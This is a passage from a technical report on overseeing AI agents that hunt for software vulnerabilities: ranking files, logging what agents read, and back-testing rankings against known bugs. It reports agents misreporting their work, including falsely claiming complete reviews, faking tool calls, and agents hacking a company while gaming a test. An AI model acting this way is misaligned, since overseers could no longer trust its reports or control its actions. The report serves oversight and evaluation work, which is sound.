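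| Agentless, which narrows the list of paths before reading code (GPT-4o) | 135 | 0 |

The strongest model didn't need the names, but it had a bug report with details it could look for in the code. An agent in an open-ended search has no such report, so names may matter more there than the top row suggests. A harness that uses a cheap model to score a list of paths works more like Agentless and probably shares some of its weakness.

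Names seem to matter more than wording or order. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents real bugs to fix and changed one thing at a time. Across three models, renaming files and functions lowered the share of bugs fixed by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. The drop was 0.8 to 3.4 points for reordering the functions within a file, 1.2 to 2.8 for rewriting code without changing what it does, and at most 2.0 for rewording the bug report. They reordered and rewrote only code connected with the correct fix, so doing the same to a whole project might have a larger effect. They did not test the order of files in a list that a model has to rank.

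The people who write a program choose its names, comments and layout, so a hostile author could use them to mislead a ranking.

### Flaws that two files create together

A score for one file can't fully reflect a flaw that depends on another. Momeu and Sen (2026) give an example in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*. It comes from ssh2, a package that lets programs written in Rust use a C library for secure remote connections. One function in ssh2 returns text held in the C library's memory, and the next call to that function frees the memory. Rust is designed to prevent programs from reading freed memory, but the Rust code in ssh2 lets a program keep using the text. The C library is allowed to free its own memory, and the Rust function looks like an ordinary wrapper, so a model has to compare them to see the mistake.

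The more files an agent has to read to find a flaw, the less likely it is to see them all. Suppose that each relevant file has an independent 80% chance of ranking above the cut-off, and that the agent doesn't follow calls into files below it. The agent will then see every file it needs 80% of the time for a flaw in one file, 64% for a flaw that spans two, and 51% for one that spans three. Related files often get similar scores, so the real drop is probably smaller.

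The studies of agents discussed here don't measure this loss directly, but work on repair suggests the same pattern. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that 49 of the 61 bugs that models fixed required changes to only one file. Of 25 bugs that they failed to fix and whose patches they had not seen in training, 15 required changes to several files. This evidence is limited, because none of those 25 bug reports hinted at a solution, and a model can find a flaw that it can't repair.

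Tools that search whole projects also make mistakes when they lack context from other functions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, compared eleven tools on 265 known vulnerabilities. General coding agents had the highest recall but still struggled with complex code. In a separate test on 24 projects, the researchers attributed 861 of 5,896 false alarms to missing context from other functions. A tool that lacks this context may well overlook real flaws too, though false alarms alone can't establish that.

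### Kinds of bug that nobody asked for

An agent can read the right file and still miss a bug because it never looks for that kind of bug. Momeu and Sen studied this by having agents audit git2, a Rust package that wraps a C library for version control, 24 times. They used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and varied the instructions. The agents filed 838 findings covering 86 distinct defects, 51 of which were not already public. A third model judged the findings and rated only one false.

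The results differed sharply by type of defect. Some types involve code marked "unsafe", which the Rust compiler can't fully check. An unsafe function's documentation has to state the conditions under which a program can safely call it.

| Type of defect | When the prompt did not name it | When the prompt named it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors and other undefined behaviour | Both models found new cases | Both models found new cases |
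| Behaviour that differs from the C library's | Agents reported cases, such as errors that the package ignored | Agents reported cases |
| Missing conditions in an unsafe function's documentation | No new cases | At most three per audit |
| Unnecessary unsafe code | No findings | 28 findings in the one audit that tested it |

The agents took 56 minutes to produce the 28 findings, each with a patch that passed the package's tests. The judge rated nine of the findings trivial and none false. The agents could therefore find this kind of defect easily, and the earlier audits had left it out because nobody had asked for it.

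The documentation result is harder to interpret. The judge rated 14 of the 17 documentation findings trivial, while a second model rated 14 of the same 17 real and more than trivial. The package also seems to have few documentation defects, since an agent filed 19 when Momeu and Sen audited a different package.

Naming types of bug can narrow a search as well as direct it. When Momeu and Sen told the cheaper model to look only for three named types, its three audits found 7, 1 and 5 new defects, compared with 18, 0 and 14 without guidance.

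In Neef and colleagues' WordPress tests, prompts that named the type of vulnerability generally worked better than open-ended ones, which seems to contradict Momeu and Sen's result. But those prompts named a type the researchers already knew was there, and the score counted only that one vulnerability, while Momeu and Sen counted everything. Both results are consistent with agents getting better at finding what the prompt names and worse at finding the rest, so an overseer who sees no findings of some type should check whether the prompt asked for it.

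### Code that the model remembers

A model may rank a file highly because its training data included published bugs in that file, regardless of what the code now contains. Researchers can test for this by renaming code or by using bugs that became public after the model's training data ends.

Chen, Yang and colleagues first tested what models could recall about 500 well-known bug reports from open-source projects. Without seeing any code, each model could recall specific details, such as the affected file or the fix, for more than 65% of the reports. When the researchers then disguised the projects by applying all four of their changes at once, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and the model took 76% more actions. It used more than 80% of the extra actions to explore the code.

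On 110 bug reports from after the model's release, the success rate stayed at 17.3% under the same disguise, and the number of actions rose by only 8%. This would be expected if the model had been navigating familiar projects partly from memory. But 17.3% is only 19 bugs, and a fall in the same proportion as before would have meant about four or five fewer, so chance could have hidden it.

Two studies of the Linux kernel found that models benefited little from remembering their training data. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested models on 834 samples of kernel code and found that exposure in training gave no measurable advantage in detecting vulnerabilities. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents that turn the patch for a known flaw into a working demonstration of the flaw. At one setting, the agents succeeded on 48.3% of flaws from before the model's training cutoff and 45.2% of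 later ones. At a higher setting, they succeeded on 58.6% and 52.4%, respectively. Both tasks gave the model the relevant code or a patch that pointed to it, so they show little about where a model would choose to look.

The ranking by Armillotta and colleagues comes closer to testing that choice, since it kept the vulnerable function in all seven of their cases that became public after the models' training data ended. A model can evidently select the right function without remembering the bug, at least when the prompt describes the right type of flaw. Models may also rank famous code above equally dangerous obscure code, but this is still an inference and has not been measured.

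Agents can also look up which bugs are already known. Momeu and Sen let their agents read the project's public list of issues, and the agents did so in all 24 audits. In one audit, the cheaper model reported 20 defects that were already public and no new ones. In an overseer's report, those defects would look as if the model had found them by searching.

### Stopping while bugs remain

A model that finds one flaw in a file may miss others beside it. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, used a model to insert one, three, five or nine types of vulnerability into source files, then asked other models to list every type present. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B's recall was 94% with one type, 62% with three, 54% with five and 46% with nine. Recall declined similarly for JavaScript, but for Python it started at 51%, dipped to 40% and rose to 59%.

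In the C files, the model found more vulnerabilities when there were more to find, but a smaller share of them. The average number found rose from about 0.9 to 1.9, 2.7 and 4.2, so the model did not stop at a fixed count. Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as effectively giving up after a few issues, but these averages suggest a less abrupt decline.

The benchmark has other weaknesses. The models it tested are old, and they gave a single answer instead of working as agents. If the model that inserted the flaws sometimes failed to add all nine, the measured recall would fall even for a perfect detector. One model's published results for Python are identical to its results for C, which is probably a copying error.

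Newer agents still stop early. None of Momeu and Sen's 24 audits of git2 used its whole budget. Three audits by the cheaper model ended within 19 minutes and spent no more than $0.40 of their $10. They mostly repeated known issues and found at most two new defects each.

There were still bugs left to find. When Momeu and Sen told the same model that an audit wasn't finished until it had 25 findings, its three audits found 30, 30 and 22 new defects. A target doesn't simply make agents invent bugs, because in a package with few defects left, audits given the same target as part of longer instructions reported only one or two findings each, none of them false. Claude Opus 5.5 responded less to a target. When asked for at least 60 findings in git2, it filed 26 and stopped after 16 minutes.

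If an agent stops partway through a ranked list, it moves the cut-off, possibly without anyone noticing. Armillotta and colleagues found that agents given a ranked list of functions examined only some of them. If a harness records the list as the agents' search plan, an overseer could easily assume that they reached the end of it.

### Copies that share the same habits

Running a second copy of an agent on the same model probably finds some additional bugs, but fewer than it would if the two copies' misses were independent. If each copy finds 60% of the bugs, together they find 84% when their misses are independent, but the total stays at 60% when they miss exactly the same bugs.

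Repeated audits overlap only in part. Claude Opus 5.5, with no guidance, found 15, 19 and 28 new defects in its three audits of git2. These came to 32 distinct defects, ten of which appeared in all three audits. The best audit missed four of the 32 and the worst missed 17, and nobody could have known beforehand which audit would find the most. Of the 51 new defects found across all 24 audits, 15 turned up in only one.

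Switching models helped somewhat. With full guidance, three audits by Claude Opus 5.5 found 26 new defects and three by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 25. Both models found 18 of the same defects, so each found seven or eight that the other missed.

These differences are mostly among kinds of bug the agents were already looking for. No audit by either model reported unnecessary unsafe code until a prompt named it. Running more copies with the original prompt would probably have found more memory errors but still missed the unnecessary unsafe code. The overlap figures can't reveal this kind of omission, because they count only defects that at least one audit found.

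Models from different companies can also miss the same flaw, as happened with the one in Responsive Lightbox. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a search was thorough. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the six models that Neef and colleagues tested. For 95% of plugin and prompt combinations, it either found the known vulnerability in all three runs or missed it in all three. But it found the vulnerability in only 48% of its runs, so much of that consistency came from missing the same flaws each time.

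## Recording what the agent read and what it skipped

An overseer can catch some of these omissions without knowing where the bugs are. Whenever an agent opens a file, searches for a word or runs a program, the harness can log the tool call and the text it returned. The log shows which code the agent read and in what order, so the overseer can compare the actual search with the stated ranking.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a log of what it read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a billing service, and checked the final reports against the logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't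 mention that its review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, and simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates may be lower in everyday work, although searching a large program for vulnerabilities also demands thorough reading.

### What to keep

To rebuild a search, an overseer needs:

- the full list of files in the program, including any that the harness excluded, with the reason
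- the ranking, with each file's score and the model's reasons for it
- the cut-off, both as planned and as reached
- every file and line range that an agent opened, and the task it was working on at the time
- how each task ended, whether with a bug report, a verdict of no bug, a refusal, a crash or an exhausted budget

The file list matters because a harness can drop code before any model ranks it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) traces a vulnerability in a file whose name has no extension. The harness recognises source code by its file extension, so it discards the file at the first step. The file therefore has no score, and an overseer who looked only at the bottom of the ranking would not find it. An out-of-date cache can have a similar effect if it returns an old "nothing here" result for code that has since changed.

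Recording how a task ended helps distinguish a finished investigation from an abandoned one. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) examined failed audits of the Linux kernel. Some agents dropped a suspected bug before settling the question that would have confirmed or refuted it. Others had evidence for a finding but left it out of the final report. One run replaced its assigned checklist with a generic review and never did the analysis needed to find the bug. A "no bug found" verdict is more useful if the agent also records which flaws it considered and why it ruled them out.

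A log entry is good evidence that an agent opened a file, but unless the log is complete, a missing entry is not evidence that the agent skipped the file. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) similarly treats any claim about everything an agent did as undecidable without evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and it recommends that the auditor name the missing record. Logs often have gaps where an agent delegated work to sub-agents, whose reads may be recorded in separate files or not at all. If there are two independent logs, their overlap can help estimate how many events both missed.

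The harness should also store the log where the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident where agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

### Turning a log into a map

Asymmetric Research's *Understanding Agents* presents an open-source tool, released in 2026, that uses an agent's session logs to map which code it read. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, already save logs of their commands on the user's computer. The tool converts each command that reads code into a range of lines and labels it with the task the agent was working on. It highlights those lines in green and draws an overview of the project, so a reviewer can see which parts the agent never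 visited and what it was looking for in the others.

Tools that track an agent's reading differ in what they count as read. *agentcov* separates lines that an agent opened directly from lines that only appeared in search results. If it can't interpret a command, it records the event as unknown rather than as a read of the whole file. *Ambits* grades each function by how much of it the agent saw, from its name alone to its full body, and flags code that has changed since the agent read it.

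Smyth and colleagues used the text that the agent's tools returned, rather than the commands it ran, to record which files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if that text included at least one line found only in that file. This method avoids crediting a command that failed or returned only half a file, but it can't attribute lines that several files share.

### The OpenSSH trial

Asymmetric Research tried its tool on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. It asked agents to look for a flaw that would let an attacker run code on the machine before logging in, and ran each setting five times with the same prompt.

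| Model and reasoning effort | Median lines read per run | Files opened per run | Distinct files across five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | about 8,300 | about 24 | 40 to 62 |
| GPT-5.4, high | about 13,500 | about 35 | 40 to 62 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | about 17,700 | about 40 | 40 to 62 |
| Opus 4.6, medium | about 30,300 | not given | 395 |
| Opus 4.6, high | about 31,800 | not given | 298 |

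Asymmetric Research gives a single range of 40 to 62 files for all the GPT-5.4 settings. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 read more code, but mostly in the same areas of packet handling, key exchange and authentication. Opus 4.6 spent much more of its effort on neighbouring components. Its runs at medium effort also varied more, and one reached roughly 50,000 lines.

Repeating the GPT-5.4 search added few new files. At extra-high effort, a typical run opened about 40 files and all five runs together opened at most 62, so the other four added at most about 22. Opus 4.6 opened 395 distinct files at medium effort, so GPT-5.4 left at least 333 files unopened at every setting. Many of these may be irrelevant to an attack before login, but a list of them would let a reviewer check.

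The trial can't show which model searched better, because Asymmetric Research doesn't report how many real bugs each run found. Packet handling and authentication are sensible places to look for this kind of flaw, and careful work on a small, complex part of a program can be more useful than a quick look at all of it. In the earlier equation, reading more widely can raise ranking recall while lowering the detection rate. If a program has ten bugs, an agent that reads the code around six of them and notices half of those finds three, the same number as an agent that reads the code around nine and notices a third.

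Still, an agent can't find a bug by reading if it skips the relevant code. When Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files, agents reported 83.2% of those whose relevant lines they had all read, and 1.8% of the rest. Even that 1.8% includes cases where the agent had read some of the relevant lines. Agents can also find bugs by running a program until it crashes, so the overseer should also record which code those runs reached.

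### Comparing the log with the ranking

The simplest check is to look for high-ranked files that no agent opened. Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors*, found that agents typically read 12 to 17 files regardless of the project's size. The agents read 54% of the files in projects with fewer than 100 files, 11% in those with 100 to 1,000, and at most 0.2% in those with more than 5,000. If a ranking puts 300 files in the top tier, a single run will probably leave most of them unopened.

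Agents sometimes skip files even when they have budget left. Kawakoya and colleagues gave agents a ranking method and a list of 13 patterns to look for. In 13 of 21 cases where the vulnerable file had more than 5,000 lines, the agents didn't open it. They typically stopped with about a third of their context window unused, despite instructions not to stop. Kawakoya and colleagues attribute this partly to the report format, which had a slot for each pattern and so gave the agents a reason to think they had finished.

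An overseer should also review the low-ranked files that an agent opened. The task label may show whether the agent followed a function call from a high-ranked file or strayed from its task. If several bugs turn up in such files, the ranking probably places them too low. The overseer should also count the lines the agent read in these files as examined, or the estimate of unread code will be too high.

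Counting the lines an agent read, as well as the files it opened, shows where it read only part of a file. In 17.8% of the runs where Smyth and colleagues' agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes a similar weakness on the SWE-Explore benchmark.

Finally, the overseer can compare each claim in the report with the log. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, so an admission warns the reader but doesn't show that the rest of the search was thorough. Citations also need checking. Kawakoya and colleagues audited 402 findings from 26 runs, and two findings from one run cited a file that the agent had seen only in search results.

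Delegation improves coverage but doesn't make the reports more reliable. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use sub-agents, the average share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

### Why reading a line is not analysing it

A log can establish that a line entered the model's context window, but not that the model worked out what the line does. The best evidence of this gap comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*. They gave eight models 265 real code changes that had introduced or failed to remove a vulnerability, and sorted the 779 misses by what the agent had done:

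| What the agent did | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| Never opened a file involved in the flaw | 1.5% |
| Opened one but reported nothing | 21.6% |
| Reported problems only in other files | 9.4% |
| Reported a different problem in a file involved in the flaw | 67.5% |

A coverage map would show at least one relevant file as opened in 98.5% of these misses. Unopened files would cause far more of the misses in an open-ended search, because these agents had a list of the changed lines to start from. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program later freed. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four wrote that the program failed to free the memory, which is a different bug, and three others called the line a logic error.

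A model may also read a faulty passage as the correct version it expects. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the step with the correct condition and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

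An agent can also read text and then not use it. *ContextBench* (2026) found that agents repairing bugs often inspected the relevant code but failed to use it. *StateTape* (2026) examined long coding sessions and found that most of what the agent needed for its next edit was no longer, or not yet, in its context. If a flaw arises from two files together, the log may show that an agent read both, even if it never had both in its context at once.

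Software testers have long debated a similar measure, code coverage, which is the share of a program that runs during its tests. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result. *Silent Success* (2026) summarises a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes of 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. After controlling for suite size, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection, and concluded that coverage should not be a quality target. However, *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) cites earlier work in which coverage predicted fault detection better than test set size did.

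Newer results suggest that the value of coverage depends on the task. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Coverage was useful for comparing the models when they worked from the repaired code, but it did not reliably indicate whether tests written from the faulty code would expose the bug. An agent searching for bugs also works from code that may be faulty, so a high share of lines read deserves similar caution.

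Coverage records are better for finding what an agent skipped than for showing that it checked the rest well. To judge how well it checked, an overseer needs to know which flaws the agent considered and how it tested for them. Some harnesses record part of this. Cloudflare's, for example, tracks coverage by area of the code and type of attack.

### A worked example

Suppose that agents search a small file server with ten source files and 10,000 lines. The plan is to read the six highest-ranked files, and the final report states that the agents reviewed all six and found three bugs. The log shows the following:

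| Rank | File | Lines in file | Lines read | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | packet_parser.c | 2,400 | 2,400 | Two bugs |
| 2 | login.c | 900 | 900 | No bug found |
| 3 | session.c | 1,800 | 120 | No bug found |
| 4 | upload.c | 1,500 | 0 | No bug found |
| 5 | certificates.c | 1,100 | 1,100 | None; time ran out |
| 6 | compress.c | 700 | 0 | None; task never started |
| 7 | config.c | 600 | 450 | One bug |
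| 8 | logging.c | 400 | 0 | None |
| 9 | permissions.c | 300 | 30, all in search results | None |
| 10 | constants.h | 300 | 0 | None |

The report is wrong about the six files, because the agents opened only four of them and read 4,520 of their 8,400 lines, or 54%. The overseer should discard the verdict on upload.c, because no agent read any of it, and treat the verdict on session.c as covering 120 lines. An agent read all of certificates.c but reached no conclusion.

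packet_parser.c and login.c, which make up a third of the program, are therefore the only files that an agent both read in full and finished examining. Even the verdict on login.c means only that one agent noticed nothing, so it may be worth having a different model read the file.

The task label shows that an agent opened config.c while tracing how login.c loads its settings. The bug it found there is a reason to ask why the file ranked seventh. But the agent opened the file to follow a lead, so this one bug isn't enough to estimate how many bugs are in the other low-ranked files.

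If the budget allows three more tasks, the overseer should assign upload.c, session.c and compress.c, which contain all 3,880 unread lines above the planned cut-off. A fourth task should finish certificates.c.

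## Testing the ranking on known bugs

A log shows which files an agent read, but not whether the ranking put the buggy ones near the top. An overseer can check this with a back-test, in which the model ranks the files in an old version of a program and the overseer sees how high it placed the files where people later found bugs.

### How to run a back-test

1. Pick a date and take the program as it stood then. Delete the later change history, release notes and bug reports, and cut off Internet access, because agents that can read a list of known bugs tend to do so.
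2. List the bugs that people reported after that date, and confirm that each one was already in the old version.
3. Have the model rank the files, with the same prompt and inputs as in the real search.
4. Go down the ranking and record, after each file, the share of the program's lines covered so far and the share of the listed bugs in those lines.

When the share of known bugs covered is plotted against the share of lines searched, the curve's height at the search's cut-off is the ranking's recall on those bugs.

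Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and ten bugs that people found later. The model ranks its five files in this order:

| File | Lines | Bugs found later |
|---|---|---|
| parser.c | 1,000 | 4 |
| server.c | 4,000 | 3 |
| login.c | 1,000 | 2 |
| cache.c | 2,000 | 1 |
| report.c | 2,000 | 0 |

The first three files contain 60% of the lines and 90% of the bugs. The next table compares this ranking with other ways of ordering the same code. Files of the same length keep the order above.

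| Order | Bugs in the first 60% of lines | Area under the curve | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 90% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Model's ranking | 90% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Random lines, on average | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Longest file first | 40% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Defect prediction researchers often reduce the curve to a single score called P_opt. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) defines it as 1 minus the area between the ranking's curve and the best possible curve. The model's ranking gets 1 − (0.76 − 0.71) = 0.95, but random order gets 0.74, which looks high for a ranking that uses no information. The normalised version in the table avoids this by giving the worst possible order 0 and the best 1.

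Another common score, described in *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024), is the share of faulty modules found with 20% of the inspection effort. The 20% cut-off is a convention, and an overseer whose agents read 3% of the code needs the share found at 3%. A ranking can score well over the whole curve and still find few faulty modules early on. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) notes that P_opt and scores at a single cut-off can favor different models.

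*Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* also proposes dividing each file's predicted chance of a bug by its length before ranking. A 9,000-line file with a 90% chance then ranks below a 300-line file with a 30% chance, because the short file has ten times the chance of a bug per line. Lines are only a rough measure of effort for AI agents. If the logs record what each task cost, the overseer can plot bugs found against money spent instead.

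### Cheap baselines

A model's ranking is worth using only if it beats orders that take almost no effort to produce. Random order gives a diagonal line on average. Modules can also be sorted by length, both shortest first and longest first, since short modules had the most bugs per line in most of the Ericsson releases. A third option is to sort by recent changes, counting only those made before the test date.

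Simple code measurements can predict vulnerabilities almost as well as language models. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) used a data set of about 220,000 C and C++ functions to compare language models with a classifier based on only 23 counts, such as the number of loops, local variables and pointer operations in a function. The classifier scored 20.3 and the best language model 20.7 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. A classifier that used just one of the counts reached over 90% of the language models' performance. When the researchers changed code so that a count rose or fell, the language models' predictions tended to shift in proportion.

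These models are old. The newest, GPT-4o, scored 5.3 without special training, barely above the 4.4 for random guessing. The models also judged functions one at a time, so the result is weak evidence of what a 2026 agent can do. It does show that a model's output can look like a judgement about security when it depends on little more than the size and complexity of the code. A back-test that includes the length baseline would reveal this.

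### The Antaeus experiment

Armillotta and colleagues tested their system, Antaeus, on 35 C and C++ projects, each with one confirmed flaw. Twenty of the flaws were in access control, and 15 leaked information. The researchers searched every project twice, once for each type of flaw, because an overseer wouldn't know which type a project had.

A keyword filter reduced the 54,462 source files to 6,668 for the access-control search and 12,547 for the leak search. Over the two searches, these files contained 186,859 functions in scope, with some functions counted twice. A model then ranked the functions and kept 6,112, or 3.3%. It kept all 35 flawed functions in the search for their type of flaw.

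Armillotta and colleagues' counts for each project allow a comparison between the model's ranking and random choice. In the search that mattered for each flaw, the ranking kept 0.4% of the functions in one project and 63% in another, with a median of about 10%. It was less selective in small projects. Choosing the same number of functions at random from each project would have kept five or six of the 35 flaws on average, so the model's ranking was far better than chance. Armillotta and colleagues did not compare it with ranking by file size or recent changes, and a simple method like these might have done well too.

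Antaeus then examined every function it had kept. It gave the model the code of the functions called directly and a summary of what the project does, who can use it and what it has to protect. The model listed each sensitive operation and the conditions that would make it safe. When a condition was unmet, Antaeus checked similar operations in the same project. If they didn't meet it either, Antaeus dropped the report, assuming that the project normally worked this way. That step removed about a quarter of the false reports and no true ones.

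For comparison, the researchers had models read each ranked function on its own, and had agents search the projects freely, both with and without the ranked set. They ran everything three times and counted a flaw as found if it was explained in any run.

| Method | Flaws found in at least one run | Average per run | False reports per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 |
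| Each ranked function read alone, Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
| Agent searching freely, Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 410 |
| Agent with the ranked set, Opus 4.7 | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
| Agent searching freely, Opus 4.8 | 7 | 4.0 | 240 |
| Agent with the ranked set, Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 598 |

Antaeus also found 20 flaws with Opus 4.8 and 14 with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, found none, with or without the ranked set.

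Antaeus with Opus 4.7 had a ranking recall of 100% for its written ranking and a detection rate of 57%. It had examined all 15 of the functions whose flaws it missed, so moving the cut-off would not have helped it find them. The GPT-5.4 version found two of the 15, which suggests that when ranking recall is already 100%, a second model is a better use of money than moving the cut-off.

The agents missed many more flaws, even with the same ranked set. Armillotta and colleagues attribute this to the agents choosing to examine only part of the set. But Antaeus also gave the model more context, and removing parts of it greatly reduced the number of flaws found, to 11 without the project summary and 13 without the code around each function. Without logs of what the agents opened, nobody can tell how many of the missed flaws were in code they never read and how many they read but didn't recognize.

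The averages per run also weaken the case that a ranked list helps an agent. With the list, the number of flaws Opus 4.8 found in at least one run rose from seven to nine, but its average per run fell slightly. A harness can avoid relying on the agent to choose what to search by handing out the ranked functions one at a time, as Antaeus does.

The figure of 5 for Opus 4.7 may be too low. In each of the 28 older projects, at least one run of the free search produced no false reports, while in the seven newer ones every run produced at least five. This pattern would appear if one of the three runs had failed on the older projects. Leaving out such a run would raise the average from 2.3 to about 3.2, still far below Antaeus.

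Antaeus with Opus 4.7 cost about $530 for all 35 projects, compared with about $290 for the free search, and produced 87 reports counted as false for every flaw it found. Some of those reports may be real flaws that nobody has confirmed.

### How much 35 out of 35 proves

A perfect score on a small test can overstate the ranking's recall. If the true recall were 92%, the ranking would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 35 independent cases, since 0.92 to the power of 35 is about 0.05. The 95% lower confidence bound on recall is therefore about 92%. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 successes in a row, and raising it to 99% would take 299.

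The bound also assumes that the test flaws resemble the flaws in a future search, and there are several reasons to doubt that:

- The ranking prompts named the type of flaw, and every test flaw belonged to one of the two types. A search for fifty types, with 3.3% of functions kept for each, would involve more readings than examining every function once.
- Someone had already found all 35 flaws. If people had found three times as large a share of the bugs in code that ranks high as in code that ranks low, the formula given earlier for biased records would reduce the lower bound from 92% to about 79%.
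- Armillotta and colleagues revised their prompts by hand. If they checked the revisions against the same projects, the score partly reflects tuning.
- Twenty-eight of the flaws became public before the models' training data ended. On the other seven alone, a perfect score gives a lower bound of only 65%.

The test also used only one cut-off in each project. If a flawed function ranked 240th of 250, a slightly shorter list would have left it out, so a back-test should record each flaw's rank as well as whether it made the list.

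### When the model remembers the answer

In its early work on Firefox, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 look for known vulnerabilities in old versions of the browser, and the model reproduced a high percentage of them. But some of those vulnerabilities might have been in its training data, so Anthropic could not tell how much to trust the result and moved on to looking for new bugs in the current version.

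Memorization is more likely to distort a ranking test than a repair test, because the model needs to remember only which file was faulty. The models that Chen, Yang and colleagues tested could often recall such details without seeing any code.

The simplest remedy is to score old and new bugs separately. *JavaVulBench* (2026) does this for each model by comparing the date each vulnerability became public with the model's training cutoff. Once the benchmark's data is in place, the check takes 30 to 90 seconds. Finding enough new bugs is difficult, because more of the existing ones predate each new model's cutoff.

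Dates are only a rough guide to what a model remembers. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, 84% of the Linux kernel samples that counted as exposed gave the model nothing useful to remember, for example because the vulnerable function was missing from the public data sets. Memory doesn't seem to explain Antaeus's detections either. With Opus 4.7, it found 57% of both the older flaws (16 of 28) and the newer ones (4 of 7). *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference in models' rates of reasoning errors when it added vulnerabilities from after the training date. Memory probably matters most for famous projects and widely discussed bugs.

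Another option is to disguise the program by changing its names. Chen, Yang and colleagues split each name into parts and replaced each part consistently, so "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite". A translator restored the original names in the agent's commands, so the program still ran normally.

Names also carry legitimate information. Antaeus's ranking relied on them almost entirely, so disguising them could ruin it even if the model remembered nothing. An overseer can separate the effect of memory from the effect of losing that information by disguising both old and new bugs, as those researchers did. If ranking recall falls by 20 percentage points on old bugs and by 3 on new ones, memory probably accounts for most of the difference. If it falls by 20 on both, the ranking depends on names.

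A back-test of the whole search also has to check the agent's explanation. Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare models' explanations with the official description of each vulnerability and the change that fixed it. When models correctly called a function vulnerable, 26% to 55% of their explanations were wrong. Armillotta and colleagues counted a flaw as found only if the report identified both the right operation and the right missing condition. Accepting any complaint about the right function would have produced a higher but less meaningful detection rate.

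### Planting new bugs

An overseer who lacks enough recent bugs can plant some in a private copy of the program. No model can have seen these bugs in training, and the overseer knows where they are. DARPA, the US defence research agency, took this approach in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which automated systems searched real software for vulnerabilities. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the 2025 final had 63 target vulnerabilities in 48 scored tasks. The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on old bugs, to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

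AI can now plant bugs in bulk. *CyberForge* (Sriram and Manocha, 2026) generated 1,034 of them in 80 C and C++ projects. It kept a bug only if the changed program still passed its own tests and an attack worked on the changed version but not on the original. *GraftyVul* (2026) takes vulnerabilities that a security company found in real software, recreates them in open-source projects, and measures how closely each copy resembles the original.

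The planted bugs need to be about as hard to find as natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using eight fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. The fuzzers ran for more than 80 years of computing time on programs with planted bugs. Three of these programs also had 50 previously reported natural bugs. In those three, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs and none of the natural ones.

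Much of the gap is due to where the bugs are located. The main planting tool puts bugs along the path that a sample input takes through the program, so at least one input can reach each bug. As a result, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers reached within an hour. In the database program SQLite, by contrast, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the code blocks that ran when the natural bugs were triggered.

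The planted bugs were also recognizable, because many were triggered when part of the input matched a numeric constant in the program. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 when it had a list of the program's constants. A model that reads code might notice other signs that a bug was planted, such as odd variable names.

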